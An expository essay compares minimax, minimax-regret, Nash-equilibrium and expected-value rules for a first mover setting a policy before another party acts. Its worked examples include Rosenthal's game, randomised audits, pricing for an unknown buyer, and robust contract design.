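# Minimax, Nash-equilibrium and expected-value rules for setting a policy before another decision-maker acts

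## The problem and the three rules

In many practical problems, one party has to set a policy before another acts, and the later act determines how well the policy turns out. For example, a lender hands over money before the borrower decides whether to repay, and a tax authority writes its audit rules before taxpayers fill in their returns. The first party cannot see the response in advance, and may know little about what the other party wants and knows, or how carefully it will think. These problems fall between game theory, which studies decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide, and decision theory, which studies one person choosing under uncertainty.

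The *first mover* sets the policy, and the *second mover* acts later. The *policy* can be a single action, a conditional rule ("lend only to people with a guarantor") or a deliberate randomisation, such as auditing one tax return in fifty at random. The first mover can use one of three rules to choose a policy. Under the *minimax rule*, it works out the worst result each policy could have and picks the policy whose worst result is best. Under the *equilibrium rule*, it assumes that the second mover will respond in its own interest and picks the policy that does best against that response. Under the *expected-value rule*, it assigns probabilities to the possible responses and picks the policy with the highest average payoff.

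Often all three lead to the same policy. A game with only three possible endings is enough to pull them apart.

### Rosenthal's game

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, discussed a game that two people play once. The first mover chooses L or R. L is the safe choice and ends the game. Choosing R means relying on the second mover, who sees this choice and then ends the game by picking l or r.

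The payoffs below come from Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn's *Learning, Words and Actions* (2013). *Learning, Words and Actions* traces the game to a 1975 paper by the economist Reinhard Selten and takes its payoffs from Beard and Beil's 1994 experiment, *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* The first number in each cell is the first mover's payoff, and the second is the second mover's.

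| | Second mover plans l | Second mover plans r |
|---|---|---|
| First mover plays L (safe) | 9.75, 3 | 9.75, 3 |
| First mover plays R (relies) | 3, 4.75 | 10, 5 |

Each number measures how much that player values the ending, on a scale where the player always prefers a higher average. You can think of the numbers as dollars, as long as no player minds risk for its own sake.

By relying on the second mover, the first mover could end up 0.25 better off than with the safe option or 6.75 worse off. Once relied on, the second mover loses only 0.25 by picking l, but that choice reduces the first mover's payoff by 7. Both players like the outcome (10, 5) best, so the first mover's only worry is whether the second mover will make the choice that leads to it.

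In Rosenthal's own version, the first mover gets x dollars by taking the safe branch. Relying on the second mover brings the first mover a million dollars if the second mover cooperates and nothing otherwise. The second mover gets one dollar for cooperating and nothing for refusing. How large would x have to be before a sensible person took the safe branch?

### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

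A *strategy* is a plan for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. In Rosenthal's game the second mover has two possible strategies, "l if relied on" and "r if relied on", and holds one of them even when the first mover takes the safe branch and the plan is never used.

A player has more possible plans when they can respond differently to different earlier moves. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) illustrates this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the player who wants a match goes first and the opponent sees the coin, the opponent has four strategies, because each must specify a response to heads and a response to tails. One of these strategies, showing tails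 after heads and heads after tails, wins every time.

If neither player sees the other's coin, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because the losing player would rather switch. The solution is a *randomised strategy*, also called a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available action. A player who shows heads half the time has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does. Matching pennies is also a *zero-sum game*, meaning that the two payoffs always add to zero, whereas Rosenthal's game is far from zero-sum.

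A *best response* is an action, or a whole strategy, that maximises a player's own expected payoff given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Write u₁(a, b) and u₂(a, b) for the payoffs to the first and second mover when the first plays a and the second plays b. The pair (a\*, b\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

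u₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₁(a, b\*) for every a, and u₂(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₂(a\*, b) for every b.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof does not show how many equilibria a game has or which of them a first mover should expect.

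### Three kinds of ignorance

The first mover may lack three different kinds of knowledge about the second mover, and the rules handle these gaps differently.

One gap in the first mover's knowledge is the second mover's future action, which can be unknown even when the first mover knows everything else. Rosenthal stipulated that both players know the rules and each other's payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. The second mover also sees the first mover's choice. But the first mover has to act before the second mover chooses l or r, and can at most infer that choice because no description of the game reveals it in advance.

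A separate gap, called *incomplete information*, concerns the second mover's preferences or some other feature of the game itself. John Harsanyi set out the standard treatment in 1967, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*. In his model, players may be unsure of payoffs, available strategies, or what others know, but each has a probability distribution over the possibilities. Each possible version of the second mover, with its own preferences and information, is a *type*. For most of the paper, Harsanyi assumed that everyone's probabilities derive from one basic distribution, which economists now call a *common prior*.

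Suppose, for example, that 19 out of 20 second movers have the payoffs in the table, while the twentieth would get 6 from l, perhaps out of pleasure at the first mover's loss. The ordinary type picks r and the spiteful type picks l. A first mover who knows these proportions but cannot tell the types apart therefore faces a 0.95 probability of r. Rosenthal noted that in this game it makes no difference whether the first mover starts from uncertainty about the second mover's preferences or about the second mover's action, though in games with several moves it does.

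The second mover may also not know the policy. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, calls uncertainty about payoffs incomplete information and uncertainty about earlier actions imperfect information. A poker player knows the rules and has the same goal as the other players, so information is complete, but cannot see their hands, so it is imperfect. The labels are easy to confuse, partly because Harsanyi found a way to convert incomplete information into imperfect information. In his method, an extra player called nature moves first and picks the second mover's type at random, and only the second mover sees the result. The first mover's uncertainty about the type then becomes uncertainty about nature's move. This modelling device does not affect whether the second mover has seen the first mover's policy.

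Whether a game is simultaneous also depends on whether the second mover has seen the policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) treats simultaneity as an assumption about what the players know of each other's choices, not about when they act. If the first mover seals a policy in an envelope on Monday and the envelope is still shut when the second mover acts on Friday, the two are playing a simultaneous game.

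### What each rule recommends

For minimax, the calculation is

choose a to maximise min over b of u₁(a, b).

The inner minimum is the policy's *guaranteed payoff*, or security level, which is the least it can yield whatever the second mover does. L guarantees 9.75 and R guarantees 3, so a minimax first mover plays safe by choosing L. Because the numbers here are gains, many writers would call this rule *maximin*; Apt and Simon call the resulting choice a security strategy. Randomising does not help, because if the first mover chooses R with probability q, the worst response is l and the guaranteed expected payoff is 9.75 − 6.75q, which is largest at q = 0.

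The calculation did not use the second mover's payoffs. If the 5 were 5,000, a minimax first mover would still take the 9.75, even though the second mover would now badly hurt its own interests by picking l. Supporters of the rule see this as its main virtue, because a mistake about someone else's motives cannot make it go wrong.

Under the *minimax regret rule*, a variant of minimax, the first mover chooses the policy whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, or regret, is smallest. Playing safe falls short by 0.25 if the second mover picks r, and relying falls short by 6.75 if the second mover picks l. This rule also favors the safe option, but it compares the gain missed with the loss risked, while plain minimax compares only the guaranteed payoffs. If the prize for successful reliance rises from 10 to 20, the two rules give different answers. The largest regret from playing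 safe becomes 10.25, against 6.75 for relying, so minimax regret favors relying. The guaranteed payoffs don't change, so plain minimax still favors playing safe.

The equilibrium rule works from the end of the tree backwards, a procedure that game theorists call backward induction. Let b\*(a) be the response that maximises the second mover's payoff u₂(a, b) once the first mover has played a. Then

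choose a to maximise u₁(a, b\*(a)).

At the second branching point, the second mover picks r, which yields 5, over l, which yields 4.75. Relying is therefore worth 10 to the first mover, which is more than 9.75, so the first mover relies. Each margin is only a quarter of a unit, but the argument would hold for any positive margin.

For the expected-value rule the first mover needs a probability p that the second mover, if relied on, will pick r. In general terms,

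choose a to maximise the sum over b of Pr(b) × u₁(a, b).

Relying is worth 10p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 7p. This exceeds 9.75 when p is greater than 6.75/7, about 0.964. That figure is the *break-even probability*: the probability of a favourable response above which relying on the second mover beats the safe option. If s is the safe payoff, g the payoff from a good response and d the payoff from a bad one, it equals (s − d)/(g − d). The first mover can tolerate one bad response in 28 and no more. (Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn print the figure 0.036 as a probability of r. It is the break-even probability of l.)

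The formula assumes that the chance of r does not depend on which policy the first mover picks. The assumption is harmless here because the second mover acts only after R. If the second mover can act after several policies, the first mover needs a separate probability for the response to each one, since a harsh audit rule and a lenient one will lead to different behaviour.

In the mixed population, where one second mover in twenty is spiteful, the probability of r is 0.95. This is just below break-even, so the first mover should play L, the safe move. Equilibrium reasoning gives the same answer when applied to the full game, including the second mover's types, because each type plays its best response and the first mover's best response to that mixture is L. How far the equilibrium and expected-value rules differ therefore depends partly on how much uncertainty the modeller includes in the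 game. Rosenthal preferred to assign probabilities directly to the second mover's choice, even when everyone knows the payoffs.

In Rosenthal's million-dollar version, the three rules can give very different answers. A minimax first mover accepts any positive x, even one dollar, because relying on the stranger might bring nothing. Backward induction has the first mover turn down 999,999 dollars for one more, because it assumes the stranger will prefer a dollar to nothing. Under expected value, the choice depends on the evidence about the stranger. A first mover who is 90 per cent confident that the stranger will choose the dollar relies on the stranger when x is below 900,000 dollars and takes the money when it is above.

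### Why "play Nash" is not yet an instruction

The equilibrium calculation found the Nash equilibrium (R, r), but the game has another, (L, l). In it, the first mover plays L and the second mover plans to play l if relied on. Given that plan, relying would give the first mover 3, so L is a best response. Given L, the second mover gets 3 under any plan, so this plan is also a best response.

The safe choice, L, is part of infinitely many Nash equilibria, while reliance is part of only one. L is a best response to any randomised plan that picks l with probability at least 1/28, and the second mover has no reason to change such a plan because nobody is relying on them.

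The problem with (L, l) is that it depends on a plan the second mover would not want to carry out. If the first mover did rely on the second mover, l would give the second mover 4.75 and r would give 5. Rosenthal read the plan as a threat, possibly an unspoken one, which the first mover can believe only by allowing that the second mover might not maximise. The threat is peculiar because it deters the first mover from relying on the second mover, who does better when relied on, whichever action follows.

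Selten's remedy was a stricter requirement, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium that remains an equilibrium in every later part of the game that can be played as a game of its own. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten explained that the idea was meant to exclude plans that prescribe non-equilibrium behaviour in parts of the game that play does not reach. The second mover's choice after R is such a part. Only r is optimal there, so (R, r) is subgame-perfect but (L, l) is not.

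Subgame perfection rules out (L, l) only if the second mover sees the first mover's choice. If the policy is sealed in the envelope, the second mover has to pick l or r without knowing whether anyone is relying on that pick. The payoffs are unchanged, but the second mover's choice is no longer a separate game, so subgame perfection can't exclude (L, l). The first mover can still reject it on the grounds that l is *weakly dominated*. For the second mover, r is never worse than l and is sometimes better, so a careful player would have no reason to plan l. This argument adds an assumption about how second movers think, and a first mover who doubts it can take the safe 9.75 and still be playing a Nash equilibrium.

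### What decides between the rules

Which rule deserves to guide the first mover depends on four questions about the situation.

A minimax first mover prepares for a second mover who does as much damage as possible. In a zero-sum game, where the two sides' interests are fully opposed, a self-interested opponent would do just that, so the minimax and equilibrium rules secure the same payoff. In Rosenthal's game, by contrast, the second mover loses 0.25 by doing the damage. According to the Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on the economics award, Thomas Schelling stressed that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests.

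If the second mover sees the policy and the policy is binding, the first mover can choose it based on the response it will provoke. The best policy under those conditions is the *commitment policy*, or Stackelberg strategy. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed that a leader who commits to a randomised policy does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game, provided the second mover plays a best reply. A second mover that never sees the policy cannot react to it.

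A first mover may be fairly sure that the second mover will respond sensibly, but still less sure than the break-even probability of 0.964 requires. In Beard and Beil's experiments, first movers often declined to rely on the second mover's self-interest, even though nearly all second movers acted on it.

The first mover can judge a policy before or after information arrives. Suppose the second mover can send a message before the first mover acts. The first mover might settle on a rule in advance, such as relying only after a promise to play r, or might read the message and then decide. The two approaches agree if the first mover maximises expected payoff and remembers its own earlier moves, according to a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement for a minimax first mover, whose worst case can change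 once the message arrives.

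## The case for minimax: guarding against the worst response

The case for minimax is that it guarantees the first mover a minimum payoff, even if the second mover is spiteful or careless. To apply it, the first mover needs only a list of the possible responses and how much it would lose from each.

In 1928, John von Neumann built a theory of two-player games for money on the minimax rule. Yanovskaya's encyclopedia entry *Minimax principle* describes the rule as each player's tendency to seek "the largest sure pay-off". Von Neumann's games are zero-sum, so each player should expect the worst response. The rule is harder to defend when the second mover has no reason to do harm.

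### Finding a guarantee and raising it with a coin

Suppose a tax authority can inspect only one of a trader's two businesses, a shop and an import firm. The trader will hide income in one of them. If the authority inspects the wrong one, it loses 9 when the hidden income is in the shop and 3 when the income is in the import firm.

| Authority's payoff | Trader hides income in the shop | Trader hides income in the import firm |
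|---|---|---|
| Inspect the shop | 0 | −3 |
| Inspect the import firm | −9 | 0 |

Always inspecting the shop guarantees −3 and always inspecting the import firm guarantees −9, so the shop is the better fixed policy.

The authority can do better by choosing at random. If it inspects the shop with probability q, its expected payoff is −9(1 − q) when the trader uses the shop and −3q when the trader uses the import firm. Raising q improves the first payoff and worsens the second, so the worse of the two is best when they are equal, at q = 3/4. The authority is then guaranteed an expected payoff of −2.25.

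Mixing helps here because no single response is bad for both policies. Hiding income in the import firm hurts an authority that inspects the shop but not one that inspects the import firm. Rosenthal's game lacks this property, which is why mixing gained nothing there. The trader may know that the odds are three to one but must not see the result of the draw before hiding the income, because the trader would then always hide it in the business that won't be inspected.

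No policy can guarantee the authority an average above −2.25, because if the trader uses the shop a quarter of the time, the authority averages −2.25 whichever business it inspects. Von Neumann proved that in any finite game between two players who may randomise, the highest average one player can guarantee equals the lowest average the other can hold them to.

A first mover who maximizes expected value gains nothing by choosing a policy at random. Savage (1972) points out in *Foundations of Statistics* that a weighted average can't be greater than all of its terms, so once the probabilities of the responses are fixed, a mixture of policies never has a higher expected value than the best policy in it.

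### Wald's imaginary opponent

The statistician Abraham Wald extended the minimax rule to problems that may have no opponent. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes this as an adaptation of von Neumann's theory in which uncertainty, or "Nature", takes the role of the opponent. Van Dantzig (1951), in *De natuur als tegenspeler*, likewise treated nature as a fictitious opponent. When the first mover doesn't know what the second mover wants, the imaginary opponent chooses the second mover's preferences to be the worst possible for the first mover.

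The first mover doesn't have to believe this opponent exists, because it is only a way of computing the guarantee. But without a real enemy, the first mover needs some other reason to prepare for the worst. According to Savage, Wald never published one and said only that the rule might appeal to some people.

Savage offered a defence of minimax. Suppose a critic recommends another policy, based on long experience or a broker's tip. The minimax first mover can reply that the most they can lose is a known and modest amount, and that the critic can't say the same of the other policy. The critic might answer that the first mover's own probabilities favour the other policy. Savage thought that even a believer in personal probabilities could still stick with minimax, because people's probability judgments are often too vague to act on, while the limit on the loss is certain.

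This defence works only when the limit is small compared with what the alternatives put at risk. In Rosenthal's million-dollar version, a minimax first mover would accept a single dollar, which is just as certain but worth almost nothing.

### The ladder, and Savage's remedy

Savage thought the plain minimax rule "utterly untenable" for statistics because it can make evidence worthless. For example, a person about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. Replacing the ladder costs 1 unit. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 from injury if it is not. The worst result is −1 for replacing the ladder and −10 for using it, so an owner who follows minimax throws it away.

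Suppose the owner can first test the ladder for free, with a test that is wrong one time in twenty. If the ladder is defective, an owner who acts on the result averages 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45. That is worse than the −1 from throwing the ladder away, so the minimax owner throws it away even if it passes. A more accurate test doesn't change this unless it is infallible, and then acting on the result only ties with throwing the ladder away.

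Savage's remedy applies the rule to regret instead of payoffs. Replacing a defective ladder has no regret, since nothing better was possible, while using it has a regret of 9. Replacing a sound one has a regret of 2. Without a test, the owner minimises the largest expected regret by discarding the ladder with probability 9/11. The expected regret is then 18/11, or about 1.64, whether the ladder is sound or defective. Acting on the test cuts the largest expected regret to 0.45. The test result now matters because the owner no longer counts the unavoidable loss from a defective ladder against every policy.

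The regret rule has its own defect, which Savage credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff. Suppose policy A yields 10 if the second mover cooperates and 0 otherwise, while policy B yields 4 and 5. Their largest regrets are 5 and 6, so a first mover choosing between these fixed policies picks A. Now add a third policy, C, which yields 0 and 11. The first mover doesn't pick C, whose largest regret is 10. But C raises the best available payoff in the uncooperative case from 5 to 11, so A's largest regret rises to 11 while B's stays at 6. The first mover switches from A to B because of an option they don't want. Savage compared this to a shopper who asks for duck instead of chicken after hearing that the butcher also has geese.

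Minimax regret can also lead people to ignore the obvious. Savage imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Either choice could turn out wrong by the same amount, so someone following the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet. Savage expected his readers to see that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment. He concluded that the rule was at best a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say with any confidence which policy is best.

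### Setting a price for an unknown buyer

A seller with no costs must post a price p before a buyer decides whether to buy. The buyer's value v lies between 0 and 1, and the buyer pays p if v is at least p. Dirk Bergemann and Karl Schlag solved this problem for minimax regret in *Pricing without Priors* (2008), and *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023) restates their solution as a special case of an auction problem.

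Plain minimax doesn't help the seller choose a price, because every price guarantees the same revenue, 0. At any positive price, the buyer might value the good at less and not buy, and a price of 0 brings in nothing. Caldentey, Liu and Lobel (2016), in *Intertemporal Pricing Under Minimax Regret*, describe the rule as leading to the "nonsensical" answer of giving the good away. This answer is the limit of the case where the lowest possible value is a small positive number. The rule then sets the price at that number, so the price shrinks to 0 as the number does.

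A seller who knew the buyer's value v would charge v and earn v. If the seller instead sets a fixed price p and the buyer buys, the regret is v − p, which is greatest at v = 1, where it equals 1 − p. If v is just below p, the buyer doesn't buy and the regret is almost p. The largest regret from price p is therefore the greater of p and 1 − p, which is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2.

**A random price.** Now the seller draws the price from a distribution with density g(p). A buyer with value v brings in the average of all the prices at or below v, counting each failed sale as 0:

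R(v) = ∫ p g(p) dp, taken over prices up to v.

The seller wants the regret v − R(v) to be the same for every buyer who might buy, so that no value of v is especially damaging. R(v) must therefore rise one for one with v, which means v g(v) = 1 and hence g(p) = 1/p. The probabilities must add to 1, and the integral of 1/p from the lowest price m up to 1 is −ln m, so m = 1/e, about 0.37.

The seller therefore draws a price between 1/e and 1 with density 1/p. A buyer with v above 1/e pays v − 1/e on average, so the regret is v − (v − 1/e) = 1/e. A buyer with v below 1/e never buys, so the regret is v, which is smaller than 1/e. The largest regret falls from 0.5 to about 0.37.

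Wald's imaginary opponent can show that no pricing policy does better. Suppose the opponent draws v so that the chance of a value of at least p is 1/(ep), for every p between 1/e and 1. Any price in that range then earns p × 1/(ep) = 1/e on average, and any lower price earns less. A fully informed seller would collect the buyer's full value, which averages 2/e. Every policy, fixed or random, therefore has an average regret of at least 2/e − 1/e = 1/e against this opponent, so its regret must be at least 1/e against some buyer.

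Randomising the price helps the seller here even though the buyer sees it, because the imaginary opponent must choose the buyer's value, v, before the price is drawn. If the opponent could choose v after the draw, the seller would gain nothing from randomising.

A seller who thinks all buyer values between 0 and 1 are equally likely expects revenue of p(1 − p) from price p. This is greatest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best fixed price for regret is also 1/2, but it doesn't depend on the seller's prior, so a different prior could change only the price that maximizes expected revenue.

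If values are uniform, the random price earns the integral of 1 − p from 1/e to 1, or about 0.20, which is about a fifth less than a seller with the right prior could earn. In return, it earns on average 0.63 from a buyer with value 1, against 0.50 at the fixed price, and 0.12 from a buyer with value 0.49, from whom the fixed price would earn nothing.

Sellers who know the same facts and all guard against the worst case can still set very different prices, depending on how they define the worst case. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) considers a buyer whose value lies between 1 and some upper limit h. With h = 10, a seller who maximises guaranteed revenue charges 1. One who minimises the largest regret draws a price between 3.68 and 10. One who maximises the guaranteed share of what full information would have earned charges 1 with probability 0.30 and spreads the remaining probability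 up to 10, which secures 30 per cent of the buyer's value in every case. *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing* (2025) also observes that the best fixed price under one worst-case criterion can be far from the best under another.

Caldentey and colleagues extended the regret approach to a whole selling season, in which the seller commits to a path of prices and knows only the range of buyers' values. Lowering the price over time partly serves the same purpose as randomising it in a single sale. Some buyers may buy as soon as the price suits them, while others may wait for a lower one. A seller who can't tell which kind they face minimises the largest regret by pricing as if everyone will wait.

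### When every policy has the same worst case

Plain minimax gives no guidance in the pricing problem, which is typical of problems with unknown types. Nehama (2017), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, studied games in which players know which types the others might have but have no probabilities for them.

In one example, two people try to meet at one of four places along a street. Each prefers a place near their own starting point, which the other doesn't know. Suppose some types of the first person go to the far left and the others to the far right. Wherever the second person goes, the two may fail to meet, so all four choices have the same worst case. Plain minimax therefore lets the second person choose a middle place, where a meeting is impossible. Nehama showed that when each player in such a game has at least t types and there are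 m places, more than (1 − 1/m^(t−1))ⁿ of the possible combinations of plans for n players are equilibria under plain minimax. With two players, four places and four types, that bound is about 97 per cent.

Nehama's refinement, MINthenMAX, ranks policies by their worst outcome and breaks ties by their best outcome. The second person now goes to whichever end of the street they prefer, since only the ends offer any chance of a meeting. Nehama rejected the more obvious repair of comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on, because its answer can change when the modeller splits one possibility into two with identical consequences. He proved that MINthenMAX is the sharpest refinement of minimax that avoids this problem, treats all possibilities alike, and never ranks a policy below another that does no better under any possibility.

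The refinement also allows trades that a single price would rule out. Suppose a buyer values an item at between 20 and 40 and a seller values it at between 10 and 30. Each names a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. With a single agreed price, some types would rather stay out. Nehama found an equilibrium with two prices, 15 and 35, in which every type takes part. A buyer who values the item at 30 names 15, since the worst case is no trade anyway and the best case is buying at a low price.

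MINthenMAX, however, gives a poor answer for the seller with the unknown buyer. Every price guarantees 0, and the best outcome at price p is a sale at p. The tie-break therefore selects a price of 1, at which only a buyer with the highest possible value would buy. The rule considers only the worst outcome and then the best, ignoring the cases in between.

### Worst cases over a set of probabilities

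Most first movers know something. They may be unable to name one probability for a response but still be confident that it lies in some range. Statisticians call the corresponding rule *Γ-minimax* (gamma-minimax), where Γ is the set of probability distributions that the first mover takes seriously:

choose a to maximise the minimum, over distributions π in Γ, of the sum over b of π(b) × u₁(a, b).

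This rule is plain minimax when Γ contains every distribution and the expected-value rule when Γ contains only one. In Rosenthal's game, if the first mover believes the chance of r is between 0.90 and 0.99, the worst case is 0.90. Relying is then worth 3 + 7 × 0.90 = 9.30, less than the safe 9.75, so the first mover plays safe. If the range is 0.97 to 1, relying is worth at least 9.79 and is the better choice.

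The distributions in Γ can also be the opinions of different people. Savage described two people who must place a joint bet on which side won a large vote. Peter is certain that it split 55 to 45 in favour, and Paul is certain of the reverse. If they toss a coin to choose a side, each puts their chance of losing at one half. If they instead agree to draw 1,001 ballots and bet on whichever side leads in the sample, each puts it at about 0.0008. This nearly eliminates the largest regret in the group without changing either man's opinion.

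*Robust Monopoly Pricing* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2005) considers a seller who has a model of how buyers' values are distributed but trusts it only approximately. The seller minimises the largest regret over distributions close to the model. Zhou (2025) gives a general treatment of first movers who have probabilities for some features of a problem but not others, and who evaluate each policy at the worst joint distribution consistent with what they know. One application is a first mover who knows how likely various circumstances are but not how the second mover will trade off one goal against another. Zhou finds conditions under which the best policy varies only with the features that have probabilities.

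### Writing rules for someone with unknown preferences

Economists have used worst-case reasoning to study contracts, in which the first mover (the "principal") sets the terms and the second mover (the "agent") then decides how to act. The worst-case criterion differs between studies.

*Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information* (Hurwicz and Shapiro, 1978) considers a landlord who announces what share k of the crop a worker may keep. The worker then chooses how much to produce. Producing y takes ay² of effort, and the landlord doesn't know a. The worker maximises ky − ay² by producing k/(2a), so the landlord gains k(1 − k)/(2a). This gain is greatest at k = 1/2, whatever the value of a.

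So among simple shares the landlord needs no worst-case rule, since an equal split is best against every worker. The difficulty comes when the landlord may also use more complicated schedules, because then different schedules suit different workers. Guaranteed gain can't settle the matter. A worker with a very high a produces almost nothing under any schedule, so every schedule guarantees 0. Hurwicz and Shapiro therefore used a ratio:

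choose the schedule that maximises the minimum, over workers, of (landlord's gain) ÷ (the most a fully informed landlord could gain from that worker).

A fully informed landlord would pay just enough to cover the worker's effort and gain y − ay², which is at most 1/(4a). The equal split gives the landlord half of that maximum, 1/(8a), from every worker. Hurwicz and Shapiro proved that no other schedule in a very broad class, including schedules with jumps and kinks, guarantees as much as half.

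Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, assumed that the principal knows some of the things the agent could do but not all of them. The agent cares about money and effort in a known way, and pay can't be negative. The criterion is

choose the contract that maximises the minimum, over every set of actions containing the known ones, of expected output minus expected pay.

Suppose the one known action produces 1,600 and costs the agent 100. If the agent keeps a quarter of output, this action is worth 400 − 100 = 300 to the agent. Any unknown action the agent prefers must be worth at least as much, so it must pay the agent at least 300 on average. The principal receives three times what the agent is paid, and is therefore sure of at least 900. A half share guarantees the principal only 700, and a tenth guarantees 540. With one known action, the best share is the square root of cost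 divided by output, which here is a quarter.

A bonus contract shows the advantage of a linear one. Suppose the principal pays 400 if output reaches 1,000 and nothing otherwise. The known action again leaves the agent with 300. But the agent might also have an effortless action that produces 1,000 with probability slightly above three-quarters and nothing otherwise. The agent would prefer it, and the principal would average only about 450. Under a fixed share, the agent can't gain without the principal gaining in proportion. Carroll proved that no contract guarantees more than the best linear one. To prove this, Carroll takes an arbitrary contract, finds the straight line that determines its guarantee, and shows that using that line as the contract guarantees at least as much.

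Carroll's theorem covers contracts chosen without randomising. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that whenever the best linear contract gives the agent a positive share, the principal can guarantee strictly more by drawing a linear contract at random. As in the pricing problem, this requires the imaginary opponent to fix the unknown actions before the draw. Kambhampati states the result for a principal who believes that randomising reduces exposure to the unknown. A principal who fears the worst case for whichever contract is drawn has no reason to randomise.

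In Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, the first mover is, for example, a school that lets a teacher assign grades. The teacher knows how well each student did, and the school doesn't. The school has probabilities for students' performance but none for the teacher's biases, and it uses no bonuses:

choose the rules that maximise the minimum, over the teacher's possible preferences, of the school's expected payoff.

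The best rule depends on which preferences the school thinks the teacher might have. If the school knows only that the teacher wants better students to get higher grades, Frankel shows that it should ask the teacher to rank the students and set the grade for each rank in advance. If it knows that the teacher is too harsh or too lenient by the same unknown amount for every student, it can allow any grades that meet a fixed class average, under a standard formula for how bad a wrong grade is. Under each rule, the teacher does what a teacher with the school's preferences would do, because the rule removes the choices on which they might differ. A fixed average would be a poor rule for a teacher who likes to give everyone a B, because it would allow that.

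*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025) compares two imaginary opponents. One picks the agent's preferences once, before circumstances are known, and the other picks them afresh in each circumstance. Both lead to the same design problem in this framework, although the second looks more dangerous. A principal can therefore examine one circumstance at a time and ask which of the permitted decisions some possible agent would choose. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) applies minimax regret to a regulator who doesn't know a monopolist's costs or demand. A regulator who cares only about consumers sets a price cap, while one who cares equally about consumers and the firm offers a subsidy per unit with an upper limit.

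The contract models give up part of the original argument for minimax. They take the worst case over what the second mover wants or can do, but they assume, as the equilibrium rule does, that the second mover acts in its own interest. Carroll's principal is sure of 900 only because the agent picks whichever action is best for the agent. An agent who overlooked the known action and did something useless would produce nothing, so if the principal had to allow for such mistakes, no contract would guarantee anything.

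### Do beliefs come back in through the list?

Critics of minimax can reply that a first mover already uses beliefs to list the possibilities. This objection has little force in Rosenthal's game, where the rules provide the list. But in the pricing problem someone has to decide that the buyer's value is at most 1. If the seller raises that limit to 2, every price in the random policy doubles, and the lowest goes from 0.37 to 0.74. By contrast, if a seller with a uniform prior comes to think there is a 1 per cent chance, spread evenly, that the value lies between 1 and 2, the best price rises only from 0.500 to 0.505. The minimax-regret seller can't weight such values by their probability, so has to count them fully or leave them out.

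The lower limit matters less unless it is high. If the seller learns that the value is at least 0.3, the policy doesn't change, because the random price was never below 0.37 anyway. If the value is at least 0.9, the solution restated in *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* has the seller charge 0.9 about 89 per cent of the time, and the largest regret drops to 0.095.

Hurwicz and Shapiro's equal split is sensitive in the same way, because it depends on allowing for workers who find effort almost unboundedly burdensome. Suppose the landlord learns that a can't exceed some limit. Every worker then gets at least a certain benefit from the equal split, so the landlord can add a small fixed charge that no worker would refuse. Output stays the same and the landlord gains more from every worker, so the equal split is no longer the best choice.

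*Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing* (2026) makes this choice part of the problem's definition by measuring a seller's regret over a "specified class" of distributions of future buyers' values. The objection shows that minimax requires some beliefs, but these can be weaker than beliefs about probabilities. A seller who assumes that a buyer's value is at most 1 commits to much less than one who also specifies how likely every value below 1 is. The seller may have good evidence for the limit and none for the probabilities.

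The value of the weaker claim depends on whether an honest list of possible responses is short enough to give a useful guarantee. Savage discussed a manufacturer of paper napkins who must decide how much to spend on checking quality without knowing how the public will react to it. Minimax can help with the unknown quality of the napkins, since cheap sampling keeps the possible loss small. But if the manufacturer can't study the public and counts every reaction as possible, following minimax means leaving the napkin business. Savage thought people in this position often have to use their own probabilities for the public's reaction and keep minimax for the product.

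## The case for equilibrium: expecting a self-interested response

The equilibrium rule assumes that every second mover acts in its own interest, as the agent does in Carroll's model. Supporters of the rule argue that a first mover who knows something about the second mover's aims but still plans for the worst is ignoring useful information.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives numbers for a game in which a firm decides whether to enter a monopolist's market. Entry costs 10. If the monopolist shares the market, the two firms split revenue of 100. If it starts a price war, neither earns any revenue. The entrant moves first, and its payoff is listed first in each cell.

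| | Monopolist would share | Monopolist would fight |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 40, 50 | −10, 0 |
| Stay out | 0, 300 | 0, 300 |

A minimax entrant stays out, because entering could lose 10. But a price war would cost the monopolist 50, so an entrant who follows the equilibrium rule expects the monopolist to share the market, and enters to gain 40. The entrant doesn't need to be very confident that the monopolist will act in its own interest. If the monopolist shares with probability p, the expected value of entry is 40p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 1/5. In Rosenthal's game, the corresponding threshold was 0.964.

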